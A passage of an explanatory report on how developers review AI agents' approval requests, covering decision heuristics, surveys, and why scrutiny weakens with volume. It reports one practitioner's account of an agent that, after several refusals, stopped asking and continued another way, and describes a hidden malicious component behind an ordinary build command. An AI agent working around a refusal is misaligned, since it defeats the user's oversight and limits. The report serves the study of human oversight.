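The spread of the probabilities changed the index about four times as much as the time limit did, from −0.12 when the probabilities were similar to −0.37 when they were very unequal. This is some of the best support for the effort-accuracy account, because the spread changes how accurate each shortcut is but not how much work it takes. The students searched by attribute more often on the problems where doing so was more likely to succeed. If they had cared only about saving effort, they would have had no reason to treat the two kinds of problem differently.

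The 15-second limit sharply reduced accuracy in the first half of the session, to 0.33 compared with 0.63 without it, but in the second half the two were about equal. The students' searches do not easily explain the recovery. When hurried, the students opened about 17 boxes in both halves, and their index barely changed, from about −0.27 to −0.29. They must have learned to use what they saw better, or to pick better boxes, in a way these measures hardly capture.

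Payne and colleagues found one possible link between search and accuracy. In the second half, searching by attribute went with higher accuracy on hurried problems with very unequal probabilities, where the simulation favours it, but the correlation was only −0.20 (p = 0.08). In the other three conditions, searching by option went with higher accuracy.

With the milder limit of 25 seconds, students again read faster and opened fewer boxes. The evidence for filtering was marginal, and the index did not change. The same ten students did change their search when the probabilities became unequal, so an insensitive measure does not explain this result. Accuracy was again low only in the first half.

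Payne and colleagues suggest, based on the two experiments together, that people under time pressure first speed up, then filter information, and change their decision rule only when neither is enough. This is a hypothesis, because it rests on a comparison between two small groups, and the second may have been too small to reveal a slight change of rule. If it is right, a busy reviewer's quicker answers are an early response to load and don't show that she has changed how she decides.

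### Whether a search reveals the decision rule

Some psychologists doubt that these experiments can identify a decision rule at all. Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks*, accept that people search in different ways, but object, as Bröder had in 2000, that researchers observe the search and the answer, not how the person combines the information in between. In an example they borrow from Lee and Cummins (2004), a machine always chooses the option with the highest expected value. If it receives information about only the most important attribute, its choices will match those of the lexicographic rule, although its rule has not changed.

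A single flexible process could therefore look like several rules. In the kind of model Lee and Cummins propose, a person adds up evidence one piece at a time and stops when the total passes a threshold. In the branch example, suppose the developer checks the cues in the order below, with the same values and weights as before.

| Cue | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the task | +2 | +2 |
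| Privileges | +1 | +3 |
| Destination of data | +2 | +5 |
| Target | −3 | +2 |
| Reversibility | −3 | −1 |

If she stops as soon as the total reaches 2 in either direction, she approves after the first cue, and an observer would conclude that she approves whatever matches the task. If her threshold is 6, she never reaches it, so she reads all five cues and rejects the command. She adds up the evidence the same way in both cases and only requires a different amount of it. Even with the low threshold, she would have rejected the command if she had checked the target first, whereas a reviewer who looked only at the fit with the task would have approved it in any order.

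Glöckner and Betsch propose a different single process, in which people consider all the information at once. Their model is a network with a node for each cue and each option. Positive links join cues to the options they support, and negative links join cues to the options they count against. At each step, every node receives the weighted sum of its neighbours' activation:

input_i = Σ w_ij × a_j

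Here a_j is the activation of node j and w_ij is the strength of its link to node i. Activation can range from −1 to 1. The next activation of node i is then:

a_i × (1 − decay) + input_i × (1 − a_i), if the input is positive

a_i × (1 − decay) + input_i × (a_i + 1), if the input is negative

The calculation repeats until the activations stop changing, and the most active option becomes the choice. Because the links work in both directions, the leading option also strengthens the cues that favour it and weakens those that don't. People show this effect. In one experiment, their ratings of how useful various cues were for judging a city's size shifted after they thought about a particular pair of cities. A reviewer who leans towards approving might similarly come to see a warning sign as less important, even though she had taken it into account.

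In this model, people search for more information only when the network has not settled on a consistent enough answer. Glöckner and Betsch suggest that people may accept a less consistent answer when time is short. That would explain why the hurried students opened fewer boxes, even if they had not changed their rule.

The same psychologists also argue that Mouselab makes people appear to use shortcuts. Because people can open only one box at a time, they may run out of time to collect the information even if they could combine it easily. Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, compared Mouselab under time limits with a display that kept all the information in view. With the second display, people could weigh the cues extremely quickly.

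In their experiments on city sizes, people had to say which of two cities was larger from up to six cues, such as whether each city had a university or an airport. Even with six cues, the median decision took less than three seconds, and a weighted compensatory rule best fitted most people's choices. People also took longer when the cues conflicted, even on problems where relying on the single best cue would have required no extra steps, so they must have taken in more than that cue.

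These results cast doubt on the assumption that weighing cues takes much more effort than using a shortcut. Bröder and Newell (2008) also question it in *Challenging some common beliefs*, a review of their own experiments. Bettman and colleagues' operation counts came from people following prescribed rules one number at a time, so the counts may overstate the effort of weighing a few simple cues that are all in view.

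### How well the search evidence holds up

Mouselab can't account for all of the changes in search. The students used the same program whether a problem's probabilities were similar or very unequal, yet they searched the two kinds of problem differently. Payne and colleagues also calculated that moving the cursor between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second, so students spent most of their time deciding where to look.

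Experiments that did not hide information in closed boxes have found some of the same effects. *Time pressure effects on decision-making in intertemporal loss scenarios* used eye tracking while people chose between losses at different times. Under time pressure, people looked at each item more briefly, scored lower on a measure of search pattern, and chose the larger, later loss less often. *The Games We Play*, a mouse-tracking study of choices that affect other people, cites eye-tracking experiments in which time pressure cut searches short and changed what people looked at first, even though all the information was in view. It also adds to the warnings against assuming that time pressure simply replaces reflective thinking with automatic thinking.

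Researchers can strengthen the inference by using choices as well as searches. As *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* explains, they can select problems on which different rules predict different answers, then see which rule's predictions match a person's choices. The search is a separate check because someone using a one-cue rule should stop at the first cue that distinguishes the options, while someone weighing everything should open nearly every box. A person who adds up evidence only until it reaches a low threshold could still pass both tests for the one-cue rule. Researchers could test the rule better by making sure that people have seen a damaging cue and then checking whether it changes their answer.

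Mouselab's disputed feature, that the students had to open boxes to see information, may make it a more realistic model of an approval gate. The developer in the branch example also has to look for a copy of her colleague's work, and she may run out of time before she finds out whether one exists. Being able to weigh six visible cues in three seconds is little help if the decisive cue is not on the screen. If the prompt did show every cue, the work by Glöckner and Betsch suggests that she could weigh several quickly, at least when each is as simple as a plus or minus sign.

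More recent research supports the view that people adapt, though imperfectly. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to find the best strategies for different kinds of risky choice, given limited cognitive resources. They rediscovered known shortcuts and found new ones, then ran a behavioural experiment ten times as large as any earlier one of its type. People adapted their strategies to the problems and generally used their cognitive resources well, but they tended to collect too little information and did not always fully exploit the problems' structure. A reviewer might choose a sensible shortcut and still stop gathering information too early.

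### From single decisions to a long sequence

All of these experiments changed the load within a decision by varying the number of options, the number of attributes, how similar the options were, or how long people had to choose. Newer work often has the same design. *Physician Trainees’ Decision Making and Information Processing*, for example, asked 70 medical students and residents to choose among three or nine drug plans. None of these experiments tested what happens when someone must make many more decisions of the same difficulty, which is what a rise in volume means at an approval gate.

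The closest evidence comes from comparing the two halves of the experiment with 16 students. When they had no time limit, they opened about 41 boxes per problem in the first half and 31 in the second, so within 40 decisions they were looking at about a quarter less information. Their index stayed at −0.22, with no sign that they had adopted a new rule, and their accuracy hardly changed. They may simply have become better at the task.

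*Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) studies this kind of learning by testing whether people discover better strategies with experience. In a version of Mouselab for planning problems, people pay a small fee for each piece of information they uncover. Their score is their winnings minus these fees, so the best strategy balances the two. Practice is only one effect of a long sequence, though, and the experiment was not designed to measure the effects of a growing workload.

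A session with 40 gambles also lasted only 30 to 45 minutes, and students could spend longer on one problem without a queue building up. Nearly every problem required a real comparison, whereas a reviewer may approve hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one arrives. To separate the effect of volume from that of complexity, an experiment would need to give reviewers equally difficult requests, vary how many they have to handle in the same period, and record which cues they open from the first request to the last.

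## The shortcuts reviewers use on approval requests, and when they work

Reviewers answer an approval request with a yes or no on one action, but most of the rules in the choice experiments are for comparing options. The lexicographic rule, for example, selects the option with the best rating on an attribute, which is meaningless when there is only one option. To use such a rule on a single action, a reviewer has to compare the action with a standard it must meet instead of with other options.

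With that change, the lexicographic rule becomes a test on a single cue. Satisficing, which already involves judging one candidate at a time, becomes a checklist in which any failure means rejection. The weighing rules still work, but they need a pass mark for the total, such as the zero in the branch example. Elimination by aspects no longer applies, because it stops when one option remains. A reviewer can also approve by default, which requires no standard.

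Another rule, the fast-and-frugal tree, suits yes-or-no decisions particularly well. *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) defines it as a decision tree in which one answer to each question ends the process with a decision, except at the last question, where both answers do. One of the paper's examples is a procedure that paramedics use to sort casualties when there are too many to treat at once. A person who can walk has to wait, whatever their other symptoms. For the rest, the paramedic asks up to four more questions and may reach a decision after any of them. This tree has six exits, compared with 32 for a full tree with five questions.

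A developer could use a tree like this at an approval gate:

1. Does the action affect anything outside her own copy of the project? If so, she reads the request in full.
2. Can she undo the action? If so, she approves it.
3. Did she ask for the action? If so, she approves it, and if not, she reads the request in full.

After one question, the reviewer would know to read in full the command that deletes branches on the shared server. After two, she would approve a command that changes a file in her own copy, where she can restore the old version. The checklist is also a tree of this kind, in which every early exit leads to rejection.

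### What each rule costs

Counting mental operations, as Bettman and colleagues did for choices among options, helps show where shortcuts save effort. Suppose a request has six relevant cues, the five from the branch example plus whether the prompt shows all the code the command will run. Each is either favourable or unfavourable. Testing one cue takes two operations, a read and a comparison. Weighing all six takes 24: 12 reads (six values and six weights), 6 multiplications, 5 additions and a comparison with the pass mark.

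| Rule | Operations if all six cues are favourable | Operations if the target, checked first, is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh all six cues | 24 | 24 |
| Count the cues for and against | 12 | 12 |
| Checklist of six items | 12 | 2 |
| The tree above | 4 | 26, including a full reading |
| Test one cue | 2 | 2 |
| Approve by default | 0 | 0 |

The checklist saves only simple arithmetic on a harmless request, such as multiplying by plus or minus one, though it seems to halve the work. The reviewer still has to check all six cues, because an action passes only if it passes every item. At an approval gate, checking a cue can mean opening a script or looking for a backup, which takes far longer than adding up the results.

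The checklist saves time when it leads to an early rejection, but few requests should be rejected. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and fail the first of six items, and the other 990 pass all six, the reviewer checks 5,950 cues, compared with 6,000 if she weighs every cue for every request.

Most of the saved effort therefore has to come from approving early or ignoring some cues altogether. Either way, the reviewer approves some actions without checking everything relevant. If a heavy workload leads her to use the rules that save the most effort, she will be using lenient ones.

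### What reviewers report doing

Salerno and colleagues asked people in a survey whether they read permission requests, skim them or approve by default, and which part they look at. 31.8% said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. People could choose several answers, so someone who checks the file name may also read the rest.

A reviewer who relied on the file name or the title alone would be using a single-cue rule. The respondents' absolute limits are more like items on a checklist. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files.

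Other answers resemble the first question in a tree, which determines whether a request gets a full reading. About three-quarters (76.6%) look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost everyone (98.1%) is more willing to grant read-only access. Most are also more willing to grant access when the agent works in an isolated environment (82.2%) or when the access is clearly limited (81.3%).

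A third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and said there were now too many to go through. Others pay less attention when the agent runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach, or when they are rushing to deliver something.

A sandbox limits the damage a bad action can do, so checking less inside one can be sensible. Familiarity with earlier requests is useful evidence if the new request really is the same. A deadline has no bearing on whether an action is safe, so a reviewer who checks less because of one is accepting more risk to save time.

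These self-reports are not fully consistent. In the same survey, 70.1% said that they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said that they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than the 33.6% who admit it. The survey also identified cues that people use but not how they combine them, and it did not compare the same person's reviews on quiet and busy days.

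A newer survey gives more reason to doubt that people reserve their attention for the riskiest requests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Nearly two-thirds (64%) often do so for at least one type. The share was highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%. It was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% of developers often approve even this most sensitive type without close review.

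Neither reviewing code carefully nor knowing about the risks was clearly linked to closer review of agents' actions. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who knew of none (70% versus 43%), even after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long they had used agents.

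Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, so the 64% is not an error rate. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers review less closely as the number of requests in a session grows, but the survey did not measure volume.

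### Bail hearings as a test case

Courts have long records of yes-or-no decisions by professionals, and psychologists have used them to test whether experienced people weigh the evidence or follow a short rule. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Dhami compared two models of how judges in two London courts decided on bail. The data covered 342 hearings and 116 judges, who had up to 25 cues to consider. In both courts, a decision tree with three questions predicted the decisions better than a model that weighed all 25 cues.

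Luan and colleagues' tree for one court has three questions. The first is whether the prosecution opposed bail or asked for conditions. The others are whether a previous court had imposed conditions or kept the defendant in custody, and whether the police had done so. If the answer to any of them is yes, the tree predicts a punitive decision, meaning custody or bail with conditions. Otherwise it predicts unconditional bail.

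Dhami described the judges as "passing the buck", because all three cues are other people's decisions. Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. Similarly, a reviewer who approves whatever an automated checker marks as safe, or whatever the agent describes as routine, is relying on an earlier judgement. Her rule can be no better than that judgement, however consistently she applies it.

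Critics doubt that this kind of evidence can reveal how judges think. Dhami and Ayton had used a similar method in 2001, when they asked magistrates to decide realistic bail cases. Bröder (2002), in *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, applied their procedure to simulated data and found that it did not lead to valid conclusions. One problem was that the procedure unfairly favored the simple rule, which could use whatever number of cues fitted the decisions best, while the weighing model had to use them all.

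Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges’ decisions*, removed this advantage. They collected 639 closed cases from two traffic-court judges in Israel and sorted the sentences into harsh and lenient halves. They built each model from a random half of the cases and used it to predict the other half, repeating this 50 times. The weighing model predicted slightly better than the simple rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The weighing model used about six to nine cues, while the simple rule used fewer than two.

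The simple rule reached the same accuracy with fewer than two cues, but this does not establish that the judges used so few. Perhaps neither model describes them well. The first versions of the simple rule that Leiser and Schatzberg tried matched only 57% to 61% of the sentences, where guessing would match half. Both judges also declined to discuss how they reached their decisions.

Even a perfect match would not show that London judges follow the steps in Dhami's tree. A judge who looked at all three earlier decisions every time, and was punitive if any had gone against the defendant, would give the same answers as the tree. In *FFTrees*, a paper on software that builds such trees from data, Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) offer the trees as a way to predict outcomes and do not claim that they describe how people decide.

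The bail research is therefore better evidence that a few cues can predict professionals' decisions than that professionals ignore the other cues. It also doesn't show whether a heavier workload makes them switch to shortcuts, because it fitted one rule to all of a court's decisions, regardless of that day's workload.

### What a tree catches

How many harmful actions a shortcut lets through depends on how well its questions separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and on where its exits lead. Suppose that 1,000 requests arrive and 10 of them are harmful. Each of the three questions in the developer's tree gets a worrying answer for 48% of the harmful requests and 8.8% of the harmless ones, and the answers to different questions are independent. (The figures are invented, and the odd values make the totals come out round.)

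| Step | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10 | 990 |
| Sent to full reading by question 1 | 4.8 | 87 |
| Approved by question 2 | 2.7 | 823 |
| Sent to full reading by question 3 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Approved by question 3 | 1.3 | 72 |

The developer therefore reads 100 requests in full, and 6 of these are harmful. If she catches 80% of the harmful requests she reads in full, she catches 4.8 of the 10 harmful requests, or 48%. She misses 1.2 while reading and approves the other 4 without a full reading, so even a perfect reader would catch only 6.

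If she could read 1,000 requests as carefully as 100, weighing every request would catch 8 of the 10 and take 24,000 operations by the counts above. The tree takes about 4,000 operations for its questions and 2,400 for the full readings, so she gets 60% of the catches with a little over a quarter of the work.

She can change this balance without changing the questions or their order, because each of the first two exits can lead either to a full reading or to approval. There are four possible trees:

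| Where the first two exits lead | Requests read in full | Harmful requests among them | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to full reading | 248 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Full reading, then approval (her tree) | 100 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Approval, then full reading | 18 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Both to approval | 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

A developer can switch strategies by approving at the first good sign instead of stopping at the first bad one. She still asks the same questions in the same order, but in this example she reads 18 requests instead of 100 and misses two harmful ones she would otherwise have caught.

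Luan and colleagues prove that the order of the exits has this effect whatever the cues are. Two trees can have the same questions in the same order but different exits. At the first question where the exits differ, one tree sends every request with a worrying answer to full reading, while the other sends at most some of them. The other tree approves every request with a reassuring answer, while the first may still send some of those to full reading later. The first tree therefore sends everything to full reading that the other does, and possibly more, whatever exits come later. For example, a tree with an exit to full reading followed by three exits to approval sends at least as many requests to full reading as a tree with an exit to approval followed by three exits to full reading.

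The effect can be large. Luan and colleagues tried all four arrangements of a three-question tree for deciding which patients with chest pain need a coronary care unit, using data on 89 patients. The criterion c, which is lower for a decision-maker who raises the alarm more readily, ranged from 0.37 to −1.47 across the four. The tree that doctors had used in practice had a c of −0.88, so it leaned towards sending patients to the unit.

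The developer's results also depend on her questions being independent. If all three picked out the same requests, the second and third would add nothing, and every tree would send 48% of the harmful requests and 8.8% of the harmless ones to full reading. Questions about whether a file is outside the project, belongs to someone else or is on a shared server may all pick out the same requests.

The 80% figure for full reading is also uncertain. Requests that get a full reading already look suspicious, so the harmful ones among them may be easier to recognise than those the tree approved. But a reviewer with 248 requests to read may read each less carefully than one with 18.

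### Where a quick rule is sound and where it fails

As in the simulations, a shortcut is safest when one cue outweighs everything else. For example, a developer who would refuse administrator rights whatever the purpose can reject a request for them without checking anything else. Early approval can be justified in the same way if an action affects only a disposable copy of the project and can't send data anywhere, because there may be little else to worry about.

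The cues also have to be valid, which means they distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. With valid cues, a tree can be accurate. Phillips and colleagues tested trees on ten real datasets and found that they predicted new cases about as well as regression and random forests, which are statistical models that can combine many cues.

But their software built the trees from cases with known outcomes. A reviewer has to learn from experience which questions to ask, often with as little feedback as the traffic judges, whom nobody told whether their sentences were right. She can become quick and consistent while relying on a cue that has little to do with danger.

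A decision tree that works well on average can still badly misjudge a particular case. Phillips and colleagues describe a 65-year-old woman with a normal heart scan and an atypical kind of chest pain. Their tree classes her as low-risk after those two cues, so it never reaches the third, an X-ray test of her major blood vessels, which would have put her in the high-risk group. A regression that includes this test puts her chance of heart disease at 70.7%. Misjudging an occasional patient may be acceptable in exchange for a quick rule, but a single misjudgment at an approval gate could let an agent delete a production database.

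Shortcuts that test cues separately also fail when the harm comes from a combination. An agent may have a good reason to read a file of passwords and, at another time, a good reason to send a message to an outside address, but sending the passwords to that address would be disastrous. A checklist that covers each action separately must either always forbid one of the two actions or let the combination through, as it would with the auditor's invoices.

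People can learn to notice combinations of cues. One of the traffic judges gave harsh sentences to 89% of Arab defendants who did not come to court. The rate was 45% to 49% for Arab defendants who came and for Jewish defendants whether they came or not. This may well reflect prejudice, but the judge was clearly considering absence and ethnicity together. Leiser and Schatzberg improved their simple rule slightly by adding such combinations as cues. A reviewer could similarly add the question "Does this send out anything from a confidential file?" to her tree, but only if she has thought of the danger beforehand.

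Familiar-looking commands that run hidden code are harder to deal with. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent asks to run `cargo build`, an ordinary command for building a program, in a project with a malicious component that silently reads the user's login key. The prompt would look the same without that component, so any rule that uses only the prompt, even one that weighs everything in it, must give the same answer in both cases. A shortcut based on familiarity is especially vulnerable because the developer may have run the same command safely many times.

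A correct rejection may not be enough either, because an agent can look for another way to finish its task. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set. If the agent does ask again, the reviewer's rule has to catch the second request too. With the 48% catch rate from the example, and a second request as hard to recognise as the first, she would stop both only 23% of the time.

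## Why review weakens as volume rises: evidence from medicine, patents and security

A rise in volume changes several things for a reviewer at once. Suppose she has 100 minutes a day for approval requests, and the number of requests goes from 20 to 200. She has 30 seconds for each one instead of five minutes. She also sees the same prompt ten times as often, gets used to harmless requests sooner, makes ten times as many decisions in a day, and has more to gain from a rule of thumb. Any of these changes could lead her to approve requests more readily.

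The choice experiments didn't vary the number of decisions, so better evidence comes from people who judge one item after another at work, such as patent examiners and nurses, and from experiments on security warnings and searches like those at airport checkpoints.

### Five causes that look alike

Review could weaken for at least five reasons:

- Too little time: the reviewer would find the problem if she kept looking, but she has to stop.
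- Habituation: she has seen the prompt so often that she no longer takes it in.
- Learned rarity: she has found that nearly all requests are harmless, so she needs stronger evidence before she rejects one.
- Fatigue: the effort of earlier decisions has left her less able or less willing to make more.
- A cheaper strategy: she chooses a rule that takes less work because the saving seems worth the loss of accuracy.

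All five lead to more approvals, but different remedies should work for each. These are predictions from the definitions and from the effort-accuracy account:

| Cause | More time per request | A changed prompt | More frequent bad items | Rest | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Yes | No | No | No | Only if she can take time from other work |
| Habituation | No | Yes | No | Partly | Little |
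| Learned rarity | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Fatigue | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| A cheaper strategy | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A reviewer who has deliberately switched to a less demanding strategy should respond to almost anything that changes the effort or benefit of careful review. Extra time and rest make it easier, while higher stakes and more frequent bad items make it more valuable. A new border colour does neither, so if it restores her scrutiny, she probably hadn't switched. Higher stakes could restore her scrutiny whether she had switched, grown tired or come to expect harmless requests, so these remedies are better at ruling out a deliberate switch than at establishing one.

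### Less time for each patent application

US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't give a reason to reject it has to grant it. A reviewer who approves unless she finds a problem works the same way. To study what happens when examiners get less time, Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 of them through more than a million applications that the US Patent Office decided between 2002 and 2012 (*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*).

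Each promotion cuts the time a patent examiner is given per application by roughly 10% to 15%. For inventions in artificial intelligence, it falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the analysis to 23.4 at the highest. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners shouldn't be getting better applications.

Frakes and Wasserman compared each patent examiner with their own earlier record and found that grant rates rose with every promotion. Examiners at the highest grade granted 18.6 percentage points more of their applications than they had at the lowest, while the office's overall grant rate was 68%. When Frakes and Wasserman estimated the effect of years of experience separately, the difference fell to 10.3 points.

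Promotion also raises pay, and the last two promotions reduce supervision, but the results suggest that time was the main cause. Grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which don't formally change supervision. Within a grade, grant rates eventually fell as examiners gained experience, even though pay kept rising, and then jumped again at the next promotion.

Obviousness rejections, which take the longest, fell by five percentage points as a share of all rejections between the lowest and highest grades, while other kinds of rejection didn't decline. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents and explain why a specialist would have thought of combining them.

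The additional patents were probably weaker than average. Some applicants also sought patents in Europe and Japan, where examiners have more resources for each application. Of these inventions, those approved by top-grade US examiners were seven percentage points less likely to receive patents from both foreign offices than those approved by examiners at the lowest grade. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time as those at the lowest grade, the US patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

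This is strong evidence that less time leads to more approvals, though not as strong as a randomised experiment, because other explanations are possible. For example, supervisors may informally check promoted examiners less at every grade.

Examiners could have granted more patents without changing their decision rule. Suppose an examiner grants an application unless she finds a flaw, and her chance of finding it is the same in every hour of searching. If she finds 80% of flaws in 45.1 hours, she finds only about 57% in 23.4 hours. With less time, she follows the same rule but approves more than twice as many flawed applications. The decline in obviousness rejections is also ambiguous. Some examiners may have stopped attempting them, which would be a change of method, while others may have run out of time to complete them.

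### Seeing the same warning again and again

Habituation can begin almost immediately. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, describe brain-imaging research in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply after people had seen a security warning twice. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested whether habituation builds up over days and whether it changes what people do.

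In a laboratory experiment, 15 people looked at warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, while another twenty changed in appearance, for example with a red background, a symbol or an animation. Each warning appeared four times a day for three seconds at a time, and people rated how severe it was.

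People's gaze rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. The decline was slower for warnings that changed their appearance. Attention partly recovered overnight, but recovery after rest can't by itself distinguish habituation from fatigue. Vance and colleagues separated the two by adding new pictures of ordinary software each day, because fatigue should weaken the response to new pictures as well as to repeated ones.

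In the field experiment, 102 students chose and installed apps from an online store on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Vance and colleagues had told them not to install any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had quizzed them to make sure they knew the four. The researchers randomly assigned 55 students to see a permission warning that always had the same design, while the other 47 saw one that kept changing design.

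| | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same design each time | 87% | 55% |
| Changing design | 87% | 76% |

Several of the other causes are unlikely here. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so they had little reason to be rushed or tired. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so risky apps weren't rare. Because the groups differed only in warning design, the gap of 21 percentage points is causal evidence that repeating the same design weakens review.

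Habituation to the warning's design may not explain the whole decline, because rejections fell by 11 points even among students whose warnings kept changing. Those students may have become used to the new designs too. They may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, since the researchers had made sure all the apps were safe.

The students still cared about the permissions at the end, rating their concern about the risky ones at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones. The rule was a simple checklist from the start, so they had no complicated weighing to abandon. They may have stopped reading the warnings, or read them and installed the apps anyway, but the field experiment recorded only their answers.

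### Reminders and drug alerts in medicine

Clinicians receive alerts in their patient records and can follow or override them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to alerts over three and a half years. The data included about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

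"Alert fatigue" is the usual name for high override rates, but the term covers different explanations. Clinicians may have too much information to sort through, in which case those who receive more alerts per visit would follow a smaller share of them. Or they may become desensitised to an alert, in which case they would follow it most often when it is new.

Ancker and colleagues found support for the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to follow a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. They accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall, so that rate had little room to fall.

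The study didn't find desensitisation. Only one of six newly introduced reminders had an early peak followed by a drop. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in later in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

This doesn't rule out habituation, because the typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. Anyone who had stopped noticing them would pay little attention to a new one from the start. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

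The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, but this is weak evidence that volume doesn't matter, because annual totals are a poor measure of time pressure. A clinician who works one frantic day a week can have fewer visits in a year than a colleague who works five quiet days.

The study is also weaker evidence of cause than the experiment with apps, because it compared clinicians who differed in other ways. It adjusted for how many illnesses their patients had but couldn't determine which overrides were mistakes. Clinicians may have ignored repeated reminders because they had correctly learned that these were seldom useful.

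### When bad items are rare

Experiments on visual search test more directly what people do when they learn that most items are harmless. People look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and the experimenter controls how often one appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, from Wolfe and colleagues. When they reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%.

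*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people needed much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Their threshold for reporting a target (the criterion, c) shifted by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity, d′) didn't reliably change.

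Such a shift can be reasonable. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, a standard result in signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors:

c = (1 / d′) × ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a wrong approval)]

If wrong approvals and wrong rejections do equal damage, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should catch 84% of harmful requests when half of all requests are harmful, 46% when a tenth are, and 10% when one in a hundred is. But if a wrong approval does 99 times as much damage as a wrong rejection, she should catch 84% even when only one in a hundred is harmful. A reviewer who becomes more lenient because harmful requests are rare may therefore make fewer mistakes in total but do more damage.

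The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that an item was harmless, which strengthens the expectation that the next one will be too. Without feedback, people in some categorisation tasks do the opposite and start to count milder cases as targets. A reviewer who rarely learns whether an approval was correct may therefore change her criterion less than people in experiments with constant feedback.

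The estimate of the average effect is probably too high. Shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the results that qualified. In most of the experiments, 2% to 5% of items were targets. Few tested rates below 1%, though harmful agent actions may well be that rare. Expertise didn't reliably change the result, so experience may not protect reviewers.

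More time did not solve the problem. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. These results are much more consistent with people learning that targets are rare than with people lacking time.

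In a newer experiment, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the ordinary displays had a T. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the researchers added 50 other displays that often had a T and came with feedback, either in a block or scattered through the task. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

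The benefit depended on what the added targets looked like. When people searched for both T and O, adding more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking suggested that the added targets guided people's search towards similar shapes. People didn't inspect more items or become more willing to report a target. Similarly, a reviewer of agent actions who sees many dangerous deletions might get better at spotting deletions but remain just as likely to miss a request that leaks data.

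The evidence that rarity causes misses is strong because experimenters control how often targets appear, but the reason for the effect is less certain. Caruso and colleagues found that people changed their criterion for deciding whether a target was present, while Becker and colleagues found that their remedy changed where people looked. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. If they are right, an experienced reviewer could know what to look for and still miss it because the work is monotonous.

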